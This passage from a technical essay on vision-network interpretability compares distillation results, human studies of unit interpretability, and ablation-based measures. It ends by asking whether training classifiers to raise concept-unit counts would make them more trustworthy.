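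But the students have different competitors. The 2020 comparison is mainly between students and baselines, while the 2021 comparison is between students and their teacher. The 2020 paper's smaller experiment, in which a VGG-16 teacher had trained without ImageNet, allows both comparisons. These are the numbers of foreground units for all three networks:

| Photographs and fully connected layer | Teacher | Student | Baseline |
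|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, first | 34.00 | 29.57 | 22.50 |
| Birds, second | 34.62 | 32.92 | 23.31 |
| Birds, third | 33.97 | 29.78 | 23.26 |
| Mammals, first | 36.80 | 35.98 | 36.47 |
| Mammals, second | 38.76 | 42.74 | 36.35 |

The teacher is ahead of the student in four of the five rows, and the student is ahead of the baseline in four. On the birds, the teacher is first, the student second and the baseline third in every layer, as one would expect if copying helps but is imperfect.

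The two papers also use different tests for "reliable", the foreground test in 2020 and the correct-class test in 2021, so a student could do well on one and badly on the other.

We can't learn much about trust from either result. The 2020 paper presents its counts without the networks' accuracy, and neither experiment used photographs from unfamiliar surroundings. Distillation may even carry a shortcut from teacher to student. If a teacher responds to bark, a student that copies its activations closely will too. In pictures of woodpeckers, the student's bark units could then count as reliable by the correct-class test, and better copying would raise the count.

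### Interpretability and accuracy across models

If having a larger number of meaningful units made a network better, the most accurate networks should generally be the easiest to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, looked for this link in nine models. They collected more than 130,000 responses from people about 767 units. For each unit, people saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to pick which of two new photographs activated it more.

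The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people picked the right photograph about 80% of the time for every model. They did at least as well with GoogLeNet, the oldest model, as with the newest. When the reference images were synthetic pictures designed to activate the unit, more accurate models tended to be harder to interpret. Training on 400 million pictures instead of about one million did not clearly make models easier to interpret.

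A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks was much easier to interpret from synthetic images than an ordinary ResNet-50, which suggests a possible link between robustness and interpretability. But with natural photographs, most differences between the nine models were not significant, and one robust network is not enough to establish a general rule.

Colin and colleagues found a flaw in the task. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, apparently because they could rule out a wrong answer from the weakly activating images alone. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original study (83% against 80%), but ViT-B/32 was further above this new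 baseline (27 points against 23).

Their own experiments avoid this problem. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and tested features that mattered for the models' predictions. Some participants clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new picture, and others described the feature in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, an ordinary supervised transformer scored 86, while four large pretrained models of comparable size scored between 71 and 80. The supervised model also did better on the description task.

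The scores did not correlate with performance on any task that Colin and colleagues examined. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The study gives stronger evidence against judging by impression, because participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task.

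Both studies measure how well people understand a sample of units, not how many meaningful units a layer has, and a network could have many more units of the same average quality. But the counts have no consistent link with accuracy either. For example, batch normalization slightly raised AlexNet's accuracy but lowered its number of unique detectors. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, dropout, which switches off random channels during training, greatly reduced the number of interpretable channels and lowered accuracy by 2%.

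### Internal measures and unfamiliar data

Morcos and colleagues did find an internal measure that follows accuracy closely. They switched off more and more channels in a network and recorded how well its accuracy held up. Across 192 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings, this resistance correlated with test accuracy at 0.914. When they used it to choose among 48 settings, they picked one of the five best 83% of the time.

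Networks do better on this measure when they depend little on any single direction. Networks forced to memorise shuffled labels were much more fragile, presumably because memorising takes up more of a network's capacity. This is consistent with the case for having many cues, but it favours cues that can replace one another, which a count does not measure. Morcos and colleagues tested only new pictures of the same kind as the training pictures, and they call data from a different source a more stringent test.

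A ratio can mislead when images are degraded. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) describes a ResNet-18 that recognises breeds of cats and dogs. Researchers edited the backgrounds and measured how far the resulting changes in two groups of channels cancelled each other out. Under heavy blur, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 25.9%, and the network's net response to the background grew by about 59% in absolute terms. Yet the ratio used to measure cancellation fell from 0.906 to 0.619, which means more cancellation and might suggest that the background had less influence.

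The share of foreground units, λ, is also a ratio, so it can rise because the foreground count grows or because the background count shrinks. It can rise even while the remaining background units have a greater effect on the answer. Reporting their absolute effect next to λ would show this.

A direct test of the argument would resemble the experiment with brackets. Researchers could train a few hundred bird classifiers with nearly equal test accuracy, count their concept units on familiar photographs, and then test them on birds in unfamiliar places. The count would have to predict accuracy in the unfamiliar places better than the original test accuracy and the network's design do. Nobody appears to have published such a test for any of these counts.

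### Training a network to raise its count

If a higher count did predict good behaviour, people might train models to raise it. The closest experiment is the other half of Leavitt and Morcos's study, which rewarded class selectivity. Even the smallest reward they tried significantly lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and the largest lowered it from about 52% to about 25%. They ruled out the possibility that accuracy fell simply because the channels had stopped activating on most pictures.

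Rewarding a network for matching more concepts could have a different effect from rewarding class selectivity, because it would not require each channel to respond to a single class. A bird classifier might benefit from separate channels for heads, wings and tails. According to *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, finding a training method that improves both accuracy and the interpretability of channels is an open problem. Zimmermann and colleagues released their data partly so that others could build automatic measures of interpretability and train networks to score well on them.

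Training a network for a higher count can also raise the count in ways that are easier than learning better evidence. The network could keep detectors that its later layers don't use, like the 50 attached channels. If the objective were λ, a network could reach the maximum by responding evenly to the whole background. Two networks rewarded for agreeing could learn the same shortcut.

Penalizing unused channels or any response to the background would prevent some of these ways of raising the count. But the count would then be part of the training objective, like accuracy on the training pictures, so a high count would mainly show that the training had worked. To find out whether the network had become more trustworthy, researchers would still need to test it on photographs not used in training, including some from places where the usual shortcuts fail.
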